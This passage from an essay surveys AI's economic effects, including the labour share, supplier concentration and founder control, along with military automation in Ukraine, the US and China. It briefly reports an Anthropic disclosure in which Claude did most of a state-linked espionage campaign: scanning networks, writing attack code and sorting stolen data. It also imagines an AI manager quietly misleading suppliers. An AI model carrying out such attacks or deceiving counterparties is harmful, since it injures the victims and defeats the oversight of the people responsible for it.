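They expect AI to meet similar obstacles. Much of a company's knowledge is not written down, so an AI has to learn it on the job, perhaps separately in each company. Where errors have serious consequences, developers can't let the AI learn by making thousands of them. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

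Surveys of businesses fit this view so far. *NBER Study Finds "No Productivity Impact" from AI So Far* (2026), a blog post about research in four countries, reports that about 70% of firms used AI, but over 80% had seen no effect on employment or productivity in three years. The 70% figure is far above the Census Bureau's for American businesses, so the surveys evidently count different firms or different uses. Top executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. The OECD's *The goals and practices of institutions supporting the diffusion of artificial intelligence* reports that institutions that help firms adopt AI cite uncertain returns and a lack of skills as obstacles. They also find that managers underestimate how much of the business has to change.

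Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that competition favours companies that give up control. They expect badly controlled AI to make too many errors to be profitable, and more and more human jobs to consist of supervising AI. Their main example is self-driving cars, where Uber and Cruise took more risks than Waymo and both dropped out. Companies in many older industries, including meatpacking and steamboats, competed by neglecting safety until regulation made that expensive. However, a car crash is public and a regulator can revoke a licence the next day, whereas an AI manager that quietly misleads suppliers might get away with it for much longer.

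They also concede a point that helps Critch's case. If a person has to approve every AI decision, they write, either the person will start approving decisions without really checking them or the company will lose to a less safe competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, which are cheaper but leave the AI making most of the decisions.

*Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer* makes a similar point. It describes an interview in which Narayanan imagines chief executives leaving most or all of their big decisions to AI, and it questions how normal such a technology would be. People would still formally control the company, but AI would do most of the management. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI could have gradual effects at first and still turn out to be unlike earlier technologies. By contrast, Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticise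 writers who assume that advanced AI will simply dissolve human institutions.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself, which they thought researchers were nowhere close to achieving. This part of their argument looks weaker now that OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of the research tasks of a few hours they are given. But faster research alone would not disprove their main claim, which is that better AI does not remove obstacles outside the AI.

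The history of electricity is mostly about existing companies that had to change. A new company built around AI has no old factory to redesign and no staff to retrain, and it could take customers from established firms without waiting for them to adapt. Patel's argument is strongest for these new companies. If they could enter ordinary markets and undercut the incumbents, automation could spread as fast as customers switched. But new companies lack the unwritten knowledge, reputation and licences that established firms have, and the companies that AI agents founded in Andon Labs' test all lost money.

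## Who gains economic power when companies stop needing workers?

If companies stopped needing workers, the owners of capital would probably gain the most economic power. Capital means everything productive other than labour, such as factories, software and data centres. Workers currently receive about 60% of income in the United States, known as the labour share, and owners receive the rest. How far the labour share would fall depends on how easily machines can replace people across the economy, and on whether any essential work remains that only people can do.

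### How the labour share can rise or fall

More machines have usually made workers more valuable. Trammell and Patel use hammers to explain why in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, and hands become more valuable when hammers are plentiful. This would change if machines could do the work without people.

Economists measure how easily capital replaces labour with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of capital, firms increase their capital per worker by σ%. A standard formula for an economy with a constant σ is

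Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ),

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and α is the weight on capital. In a competitive market, each worker earns what one more worker would add to output. The labour share is then

(1 − α) / [α(K/L)^ρ + (1 − α)].

Suppose α is 0.4, and choose units so that K/L starts at 1. The labour share is then 60%. Suppose capital per worker rises a hundredfold. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and (K/L)^ρ is 10, so the labour share falls to 0.6/4.6, or 13%. If σ is 2/3, then ρ is −0.5 and (K/L)^ρ is 0.1, so the labour share rises to 0.6/0.64, or 94%. At σ = 1 it would stay at 60%.

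| After capital per worker rises 100-fold | σ = 2 | σ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share (60% before) | 13% | 94% |
| Output per worker | 21 times higher | 2.4 times higher |
| Wages | 4.6 times higher | 3.8 times higher |
| Total income from capital | 46 times higher | 62% lower |

When σ is 2/3, owners have a hundred times as much capital as before but earn less than half as much from it. Trammell and Patel compare them to owners of desert oases who keep digging new ones until water is almost free. When σ is 2, workers receive a small share of total income, yet their wages rise slightly more than when σ is 2/3. A falling labour share therefore means that workers are losing ground relative to owners, but they may still be getting richer.

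Most historical evidence puts σ below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. They also point out that inventors mostly look for ways to save labour, which would make less sense if labour were not the bottleneck. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a reply to their essay, Albrecht agrees that most estimates are well below 1.

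But those estimates come from economies in which machines could not do most jobs. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) treat AI and people as perfect substitutes within a single task, such as reviewing a contract. They set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5, which means that different tasks still depend on one another. As AI takes over more tasks, extra capital creates less need for people, so the economy's overall σ can change. Nobody has measured σ under full automation, because no economy has been fully automated.

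Jones and Tonetti (2026) show that the split of income between labour and capital depends heavily on the last few tasks. If machines eventually do everything, labour's share falls to zero. If people permanently keep some essential tasks, capital's share falls to zero instead, because those tasks hold back growth and take up a growing share of spending. In a middle case, the human tasks dwindle but never disappear, and capital keeps about a third of income. An economy with 99% automation and one with 100% could therefore end up distributing income in opposite ways. They would diverge slowly, though, because Jones and Tonetti expect these "weak links" to delay very fast growth for decades, even if every task is eventually automated.

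### Wages when AI can do everything

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what people would earn if AI could do every kind of work, given enough computing power. In the simplest version of his model, where all work is essential to growth, output eventually becomes

Y = A(Q + H),

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to reproduce all human work, and A is the output from one unit of computing. Computing and labour simply add up, which makes them perfect substitutes, with an infinite σ.

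A worker then earns what the computing needed to replace her would cost. If an AI system needs $30 of computing to do an hour of an accountant's work, no firm will pay an accountant more than $30 an hour. But she can still earn $30, however good the AI is, because hiring her frees that computing for other uses. Labour's share of income is H/(Q + H), where H is the computing needed to replace all human workers and Q is the computing available. This share falls towards zero as Q grows.

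Labour's share of income might not fall below half for a while. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and 10^21 for all the world's computers together. At the lower figure, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10^25 operations per second, 80,000 times as many as the computers. If AI needed as much computing as a brain to do a person's work, labour would receive most of the income until computing had grown about 80,000-fold. If AI needed less, labour would lose its majority share after less growth.

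Restrepo also argues that total wages would be higher than before AI, because otherwise workers would do better to set up a zone without AI and produce what they always had. He acknowledges that this argument fails if something other than computing and skill is scarce. People in the zone would need land and energy, and AI-run companies might outbid them for both. He also compares final wages only with those in an economy that has no computing, so wages could peak during the transition and then fall. Restrepo expects a group's pay to drop when AI learns the last task that only its members could do.

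Korinek and Suh are more pessimistic in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. Wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough, but they collapse if AI can do everything people can. They may fall earlier if automation frees up workers faster than new capital creates a need for them.

Other economists expect human services to keep income more widely spread. A paper by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026), shows that automating part of a job can raise a worker's income by making the remaining parts more valuable. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode on Restrepo's paper, Benzell and Fradkin suggest that work society reserves for people could keep labour's share of income above zero for centuries.

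Wages in jobs where customers value human contact depend on whether those customers would accept AI as a substitute. A therapist whose patients insist on a human can raise her fees as they grow richer, but if they would switch to an AI for a tenth of the price, that option limits what she can charge. Restrepo expects some of these jobs, such as hospitality and live performance, to survive, but without rising wages. He thinks enough computing can make up for a missing human touch, so AI would take over any such job once human workers became expensive enough.

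Workers would have less leverage than they do now, even if they were well paid for human services. A strike by power station crews would stop much of the economy, whereas a strike by musicians would only disappoint their audiences. Restrepo notes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but in the world he describes, our absence would make little difference.

### The next few years

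Korinek and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the period up to 2030. They describe three scenarios but don't assign probabilities to them. Their paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, which is part of the AI company Anthropic.

| Scenario for 2030 | Share of the economy's tasks that AI performs | Labour share | Total labour income, compared with no AI | Total capital income, compared with no AI |
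|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 59% | 0.6% higher | 3% higher |
| Substantial | 12% | 56% | 1.4% higher | 19% higher |
| Extreme | 30% | 45% | 0.5% higher | 81% higher |

In the extreme scenario, the economy is almost a third larger than it would have been without AI, and nearly all of the extra income goes to owners. Workers' total income barely changes, but pay in office and professional jobs is 11.5% lower than it would have been, while pay in other jobs, such as construction, is 34% higher. The higher pay in these other jobs depends on the assumption that robots do not improve quickly. If they did, electricians' pay could soon fall too.

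Labour market data do not yet show which scenario is closest. Studies of young workers, whom firms can stop hiring without dismissing anyone, give mixed results. In the United States, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. In France, the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Young Canadians' chances of being hired also fell in jobs with little exposure to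 AI.

The American and French results would fit a pattern of firms automating by leaving junior posts empty, but the Canadian result suggests that a weak economy can produce much the same pattern. Korinek and colleagues say that the small effects so far are consistent with either a modest scenario or the very beginning of an extreme one.

### Would one AI supplier dominate?

If most companies ran on one supplier's AI, that supplier could raise its prices or cut off a customer's whole workforce. One supplier is more likely to gain this position if AI is a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than two.

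*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argues that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, because a model is expensive to train but costs little to run for each additional question. If two firms each spend $1 billion to train equally good models, the second billion is in a sense wasted. A popular model also brings in more user data, which may improve the model and attract more users. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) adds that parts of the AI supply chain already have only one or a few suppliers.

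The best reply is from Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. They accept that the best model is expensive, but argue that rivals can match it cheaply a little later. OpenAI spent over $100 million to train GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a better one for just over $5 million. Goldstein and Salib also cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. Because performance improves slowly as computing power increases, a model that is nearly as good can cost far less.

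They doubt that user data gives the leader much of an advantage either. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check. Well-designed problems are the scarce input, and engineers can create them without users. Customers also have different tastes, so some will pay for one company's model even if another is better on average.

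Followers would still need a lot of money if they relied only on the trend of costs halving every eight months. Matching a $1 billion model would cost them about $600 million after six months and $125 million after two years. DeepSeek did much better than the trend, but its cost figure leaves out the research done before the final training run. Goldstein and Salib reply that this research is now done, so anyone can use it.

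Goldstein and Salib also describe a future in which AI companies are enormous but not very profitable. By 2045, the world economy is about six times its present size, and four AI companies have automated 6% of it. Each takes in $10 trillion a year, but competition holds profits to 1% of sales, or $100 billion, which is about what Apple or Google earns now. Customers receive most of the benefit. Even with such low profit margins, these companies would be immensely powerful, as Goldstein and Salib acknowledge, and a government would think hard before confronting a firm that did so much of the country's work.

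Automated research could undermine their argument. If followers were six months behind and AI made the leader's research ten times faster, the leader could make as much progress as would take five years at today's pace before they matched its current model. A leader that kept its best AI for its own research could then pull away. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as humans', so research could speed up very quickly once AI can replace researchers.

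The leader's rivals would also have automated researchers, though slightly worse ones, and could copy whatever the leader published or sold. The leader would therefore keep pulling ahead only if it gained more from having better AI than its rivals gained from copying it. OpenAI's agents already do a substantial part of its research, but Anthropic and Google are still competing with it at the frontier.

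Goldstein and Salib concede that the markets for chips and chip-making machines are more concentrated than the market for models, so suppliers in those markets might take much of the profit. Large companies may also have an advantage in using AI. Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Scale*, point out that adapting AI to a task has a fixed cost, which a large firm can spread over more work. For computer vision (software that interprets images), they project that 23% of American firms will have automated by 2035, and that these firms will account for 60% of employment. They expect the labour share to fall at first and later recover.

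### Owning shares and holding control

Competition between AI companies would not by itself spread their ownership among more people. According to Trammell and Patel, the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the public stock that households hold, and the poorer half own 1%. Much of the poorer half's wealth is in houses, which contribute almost nothing to automated production.

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes and 0.75 for American wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the figure for incomes would rise to about 0.75. Trammell and Patel suggest it could reach something like 0.95, because the rich own more of the assets that automation favours. The highest figure on record for a country's incomes is 0.63, in South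 Africa in 2014.

They expect the gap to keep growing after that, because the rich save more and have access to better investments. If one fortune grows by 10% a year and another of the same size by 8%, the first will be two and a half times as large after 50 years. At present, capital accumulation eventually raises wages and lowers returns, which limits this process. Under full automation that limit would disappear, leaving only redistribution or the heirs' extravagance to hold the process back. Their argument assumes full automation, and if Jones and Tonetti's weak links last, the process may never start.

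Limited access to private companies is part of the problem. By Trammell and Patel's figures, the share of American corporate capital in private firms rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Anthropic, for example, announced in February 2026 that private investors had valued it at $380 billion. When it went public on November 19, the offer price implied a value of about $1.5 trillion. The public missed that fourfold rise, though anyone with a brokerage account can now buy the shares.

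Investors who bought shares in Anthropic's IPO gained little control over the company. The offering raised about $81 billion, the most on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That is only around 5% of the company's value. According to *Fortune*'s October 2026 article on the share structure, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds that share.

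The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing this vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though it can be amended.

There are reasonable arguments for such a structure. It could let the company turn down profitable but dangerous work that ordinary shareholders would demand, and the trust is a check on the founders that many founder-controlled companies lack. But the structure separates income from power almost completely. If every American received an equal number of Anthropic's public shares, the profits would be spread widely but the same people would still run the company. Founders who control the votes in an ordinary firm also need their employees' cooperation, and automating the firm would remove that constraint.

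### The intelligence curse

Companies and governments invest in people partly because they depend on them. A company trains its staff because skilled staff earn it more money, and a government funded by income tax has a financial reason to want healthy, educated taxpayers. *The Intelligence Curse* (Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, 2025) argues that automation would remove this incentive. If governments received most of their revenue from a few automated firms, they could neglect schools and hospitals without becoming poorer. Over time, citizens with little bargaining power might also lose their political influence, one route to what writers on AI risk call gradual disempowerment.

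The name refers to the "resource curse", in which some governments with large oil revenues have little need to tax their citizens, and so little need to listen to them. Political scientists disagree about how general this pattern is. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 states and found that oil wealth tended to go with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over time, some as far back as 1800, and did not find that resource wealth made them more authoritarian.

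Several resource-rich states are clear exceptions to the curse. Norway was a stable democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and remained one. Botswana found diamonds in 1967, a year after independence, when it was very poor and its institutions were new. It has held multiparty elections ever since, and in 2024 the party that had governed since independence lost and handed over power. Even some oil monarchies, such as Kuwait, pay for their citizens' schooling and health care. A government can evidently spend money on its people even when that money doesn't come from their work.

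These cases weaken the claim that such revenue ruins a democracy by itself. They are less reassuring about full automation, because both states have a source of money that needs few workers but still need workers for everything else. Norway's oil industry employs a small part of the workforce, and the state needs everyone else to teach, build, nurse and pay taxes. Botswana's government relies on human officials, police officers and soldiers.

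Democracy could also make the gains easier to share. Trammell and Patel argue that voters could tax capital heavily without worrying about discouraging hard work, because the economy would no longer depend on it, though owners could still move their capital abroad. But voters would have to keep control of the government after losing most of their economic leverage, which Norway's voters have never had to do.

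## How much of a military has been automated?

Drones do most of the damage in the war between Russia and Ukraine, but people still steer most of them and choose most of their targets. Drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Ukraine's defence ministry put their share of all hits on Russian forces at about 90% in July 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Підрозділи безпілотних систем з початку 2026 року уразили понад 1 млн* (2026). Neither figure measures autonomy. The most common weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft carrying explosives, which a pilot flies into the target using the view from its camera.

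Remote control moves a soldier away from danger, while autonomy gives part of the soldier's job to the machine. A simple test of autonomy is whether a drone carries on after losing its link to the operator, since a purely remote-controlled one drifts off or crashes.

| Function | What machines do in 2026 | Where a person still acts |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Drones, satellites and microphones collect data, and software combines it on one map | Pilots fly most reconnaissance drones, and analysts check the results |
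| Target recommendation | Software picks out objects in video and suggests targets | A commander decides whether to strike |
| Terminal guidance | A computer on the drone steers it through the last part of its flight | An operator usually chooses the target, or at least the area |
| Supply and evacuation | Ground robots carry food, ammunition and a few of the wounded | Operators drive nearly all of them, and soldiers load them |
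| Ground assault | Armed robots and drones fire on positions and sometimes hold them | Operators aim and fire, and infantry occupy most ground |
| Air and missile defence | Interceptors home in on their targets, and some batteries can fire automatically | An operator locks on, or switches the automatic mode on |
| Cyber operations | AI agents find weaknesses, break in and sort stolen data | People choose the victims and approve the main steps |
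| Staff planning | Experimental agents help with plans and battle management | Officers make the plans and give the orders |

### Finding and choosing targets

Ukraine's armed forces combine sensor data in Delta, a program that volunteers started in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers. It now takes in drone video, satellite images, data from sound detectors and reports that civilians send through a chatbot. AI helps analyse the video. The software also tracks which drones are friendly and keeps them out of each other's way, which matters because the army uses about 400 types.

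Drone missions still take a lot of human work. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch for drone units, flew 274,850 reconnaissance missions and 435,700 strike missions between September and November 2026, according to UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026). They hit 188,145 targets, or one for every 2.3 strike missions. According to CSIS, on a typical mission an engineer prepares the explosives, a pilot flies each drone, another operator watches the sensor feeds and a commander decides whether to attack. It may take three to six people to get one FPV drone to its target.

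The nearest American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, which pools intelligence and helps officers select targets. The Pentagon made it a permanent, formally funded programme in March 2026. Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran have also used AI to help choose targets. CSIS points out that Maven was built to show what the enemy is doing, which is a different job from directing thousands of drones.

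### When the radio link fails

Jamming is the main reason for giving drones more autonomy. Both armies jam radio signals, and an FPV drone is most vulnerable to jamming near its target. With terminal guidance, the drone's computer tracks the target in the camera image and steers the drone to it without the pilot.

Ukrainian hits with this kind of guidance rose tenfold in 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. The defence ministry and Brave1, the government's defence technology programme, also ran the country's first large trial of these guidance modules. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving vehicle from more than 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. RBC-Ukraine reports that six of seven companies passed. The standard was fairly lenient. Passing required two hits in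 three attempts, so a module that hit half the time would have had an even chance.

The tenfold figure doesn't include a total, so these hits could still be a small share of all drone strikes. Many units have also avoided jamming while keeping the pilot, by using fibre-optic drones, which trail a long cable and send no radio signal for the enemy to jam. These make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about 20%, according to Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*.

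With terminal guidance, a person usually chooses the target. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, which draws on the *New York Times*, reports that operators sent the drone to the station but that it chose its final target itself. Its makers had apparently trained it to recognise propane tanks, but it failed to get around a building and exploded before reaching any. In the wreckage of similar drones, investigators found an Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars and no antenna for remote control.

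By the usual definition, this was an autonomous weapon, because it selected a target after launch without further human action. The headline of Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, goes further. CSIS says nobody has fielded a drone that handles a whole mission alone, from route to strike, though it also says Russia is already fielding "fully autonomous systems". The disagreement is partly about whether choosing the petrol station counts as choosing the target. I think it partly does, but a person who picks a neighbourhood has much less control over who dies than one who picks a vehicle.

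Russia is still using autonomously guided drones and struck Kyiv with them on 2 December, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. The brief also cites an analyst who thinks Russia is using Ukrainian cities to calibrate its guidance systems. LB.ua reports that Ukraine's Bumblebee drones can work with or without a pilot. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish test in January in which a drone ranked possible targets and struck one, though it relied on a map that people had drawn and a pilot stood by.

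Neither Russia nor Ukraine publishes a count of attacks in which a machine chose the target. An expert cited in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects human operators to remain for years, because a drone that makes a navigation error on a 200-kilometre flight could attack civilians or its own side.

### Ground robots

Drones have made it extremely dangerous to drive near the front, so Ukraine increasingly sends supplies by robot. Its ground robots completed almost 2,000 missions in November 2025 (UNN, *Unmanned systems account for up to 60% of enemy casualties*), 7,511 in January 2026 and 31,398 in October 2026 (Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, 2026). Part of this rise may be better record-keeping, because units now earn points for each logged mission and can exchange them for equipment. But ground robots have clearly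 become routine. General Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said in spring 2026 that they did more than 60% of the army's supply transport, according to Novyny.LIVE.

Ground robots do much less to evacuate the wounded than to carry supplies. They handle no more than 0.3% of medical evacuations, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026), probably because a wounded soldier may not survive a long, rough ride under fire without a medic. The article mainly describes a robot that drove almost 20 kilometres without an operator, but soldiers first had to scan the route with a laser to build a three-dimensional model of it. The unit called the drive a world first for a combat mission, which suggests that people still do much of the driving.

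The loads can also be small. One special operations unit's robots moved 41 tonnes of supplies and rescued 45 soldiers over the summer of 2026, according to London Loves Business' *The machines taking the bullets* (2026). That is about 450 kilograms of supplies a day, though the robots spared people some very dangerous journeys.

Robots have taken over more of the infantry's work in defending positions than in any other task. In late 2025, a Ukrainian unit reportedly held part of the front for 45 days using one robot armed with a machine gun, with no soldiers at the position. An operator controlled the robot remotely, and it needed reloading and maintenance every 48 hours (Kirichenko, 2026, *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*). Kirichenko nevertheless argues that robots cannot replace infantry. A robot can stop people from crossing a field, but it can't easily search a cellar or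 repair itself.

Infantry now often act as observers and leave the killing to drones, according to a Ukrainian drone officer quoted by UNIAN. Russia still attacks on foot, but often in groups of only a few people, where it once sent dozens. Ukraine's Third Army Corps plans to replace a third of its infantry at the front with robots.

### Air defence

Air defence systems such as Patriot and Phalanx had automatic modes long before the war in Ukraine. Ukraine's newer interceptor drones are less automated. An operator finds the incoming drone and locks on, and the interceptor then steers itself into it, even through jamming or bad weather. Ukraine was building more than 1,500 interceptors a day at the start of 2026, according to UNN's *Ukraine produces over 1,500 anti-Shahed drones daily* (2026).

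Even so, air defence takes a lot of people. UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* reports that Russia launched more than 1,900 attack drones and decoys between 22 and 28 November, and that Ukraine stopped about 83% of them. Pilots, missile crews, jamming units, mobile gun teams and drone units all took part in the defence. Ukraine stopped 91% of the slower drones but only 77% of the jet-powered ones, which made up nearly 60% of the total. Faster targets leave less time for a person to lock on, so they will probably add to the pressure to automate that step too.

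### Cyber operations and staff work

Cyber operations are easier to automate than fighting, because the whole job takes place on computers. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about a group it linked to the Chinese state. The group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, including scanning networks, writing attack code and sorting stolen data. People chose the victims and approved a handful of important steps, such as moving from scanning to breaking in. Some passwords that Claude reported obtaining did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. An attack meant to shut down a power grid during a war might need much closer timing and control than this espionage did.

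Staff planning has changed less, at least in public. In January 2026 the Pentagon began Agent Network, a project to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, including campaign planning, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The Pentagon's strategy memo (Department of War, 2026) required first demonstrations to users within six months, but a demonstration does not show that commanders rely on the agents. The Pentagon also depends on companies for its best models, and has been in a dispute with Anthropic over how it may use Anthropic's.

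Ordinary units are some way behind these plans. Soldiers told CSIS that they were still struggling with badly fitting versions of the Army's map app.

### The American reorganisation

On 30 September 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memo creating Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to prepare a new Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. Hegseth wants the command to buy and adapt drones much faster than the usual procurement system allows, with engineers and companies working alongside frontline units, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). In an early assessment, Ryan (2026) explains that the command would have its own staff, budget and purchasing powers, and would support the existing regional commands.

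The Pentagon had begun to centralise this work a few months earlier, when its memo *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* put several drone and counter-drone groups under one office, which now leads Project Agincourt. One of those groups, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, started in late 2025 with $225 million. The Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for it in fiscal 2027, though Congress could refuse.

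Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL, run the project. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), their memo of 30 November set deadlines of 4 December for directing the services on robotics careers, the end of the year for consulting Congress on the command's powers, and 7 January for sending the president a proposed commander. They aim for "initial operational capability" by October 2027, meaning that the command can start work but may not be complete.

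Accounts differ on how much of this needs Congress. Vincent reports that a new command must be authorised in law. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* argues that the president can create the command under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, as with Space Command in 2019. On that reading, the Senate would still have to confirm the four-star commander, and the special budget and purchasing powers might need legislation. If Congress does nothing, West and Strasiser suggest that Hegseth delegate powers he already has. The command could therefore be set up on time without the powers that were the main reason for creating it.

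The Senate Armed Services Committee has a rival plan. Section 917 of its defence bill for fiscal 2027 would authorise a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. The command would have its own budget line, career fields and authority to test weapons, but more limited purchasing powers. The House has no equivalent provision, so the final law may leave the command out.

The Army issued its own instructions on 1 October. It is creating a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and wants to speed up several kinds of system so that units have them by fiscal 2028, which ends in September 2028:

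- autonomous fires, meaning artillery, rockets and similar weapons
- combat vehicles
- boats for resupply
- machines that breach obstacles such as minefields
- systems for reconnaissance and finding targets
- systems that let crewed and uncrewed vehicles work together

These are plans, and the deadlines for earlier targets are only now arriving. In an April 2025 memo, Hegseth ordered the Army to put unmanned systems in every division by the end of 2026 (Department of Defense, 2025). CSIS also doubts that centralisation will fix the main problem. Ukraine built Delta from what frontline units asked for, while each American service is developing its own software to connect its weapons, often on top of Maven. In May 2026, the Army held a hackathon as part of its effort to make its systems work together.

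### China's programmes

China's armed forces have not fought a major war since 1979, so there are no battlefield figures to compare with Ukraine's. It is fairly clear, though, that the government wants more automation. Its 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon, and the September 2025 parade in Beijing included uncrewed aircraft, ground robots and large underwater drones.

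In January 2026 China's state broadcaster, CCTV, showed a test in which one soldier supervised more than 200 drones. The drones divided the tasks among themselves and could reportedly continue if they lost contact with the operator. In Ukraine each drone on a mission usually has its own pilot, so a swarm like this would be a large advance if it worked in combat. The test is weak evidence that it would, because the military chose to broadcast it.

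Chinese defence experts have been more cautious about military AI than the country's parades suggest. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University read dozens of their Chinese-language journal articles. Many of the experts worried that the armed forces lacked good data and reliable networks, and doubted that commanders could trust AI systems. The articles predate the newest models, but better models would not by themselves supply combat data or secure networks.

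China is also a supplier in the current war. Ukrainian authorities estimate that about 60% of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China, according to The Insider.

### Fewer soldiers, or different ones?

So far, robots have mostly moved military work from one group of people to another. Russia and Ukraine both still have to recruit, and Ukraine is short of soldiers despite its drones. Some of the new jobs are to counter the other side's machines. According to Syrskyi, Russia was urgently forming four regiments, 24 battalions and 162 batteries in spring 2026 to fight Ukrainian drones. The United States is creating career paths for people who operate and maintain robots.

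Many more people work behind the front. Syrskyi said that Russia planned to build 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, or 20,000 a day. A Ukrainian soldier and former member of parliament told UA.News that Ukraine planned to build 8–9 million (*Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year*, 2026). *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026) reports that more than 160 Ukrainian companies make them. Each drone usually flies only once, so the factories cannot stop for long.

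The benefits are still large. The Unmanned Systems Forces reported 82 of their soldiers killed between September and November, and claimed to have killed or wounded 50,289 Russians. Ukraine's verified drone hits rose from about 105,800 in January to 257,264 in October, according to the ministry's figures in UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck more* (2026), although growth nearly stopped after August. No public figure shows how many more people this took, so we can't tell how much output per soldier has risen.

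Using drones instead of crewed aircraft can also save the work of rescuing people, because a downed drone has no crew. When Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, rescuing its two crew members took 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel, by CSIS's count.

Larger savings would require one person to control many machines. Suppose a mission uses four drones and seven people: four pilots, a sensor operator, an engineer and a commander. Terminal guidance lets the pilots relax for the last few hundred metres, but the mission still needs all four. If the drones could fly the whole mission under one supervisor, the team would shrink to four and could perhaps send eight drones as easily as four, though someone would still have to fit the explosives.

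## Would automation shift the balance of power between states?

Automation would probably favour states that can build machines in large numbers over states whose main advantage is a large population. On present figures China has the most to gain, because it installs more factory robots than the rest of the world combined. But armies often misuse new equipment, and rivals copy it. Automation could therefore change how states fight without much changing their ranking in power, unless one economy began to grow far faster than the others.

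### Doing without soldiers

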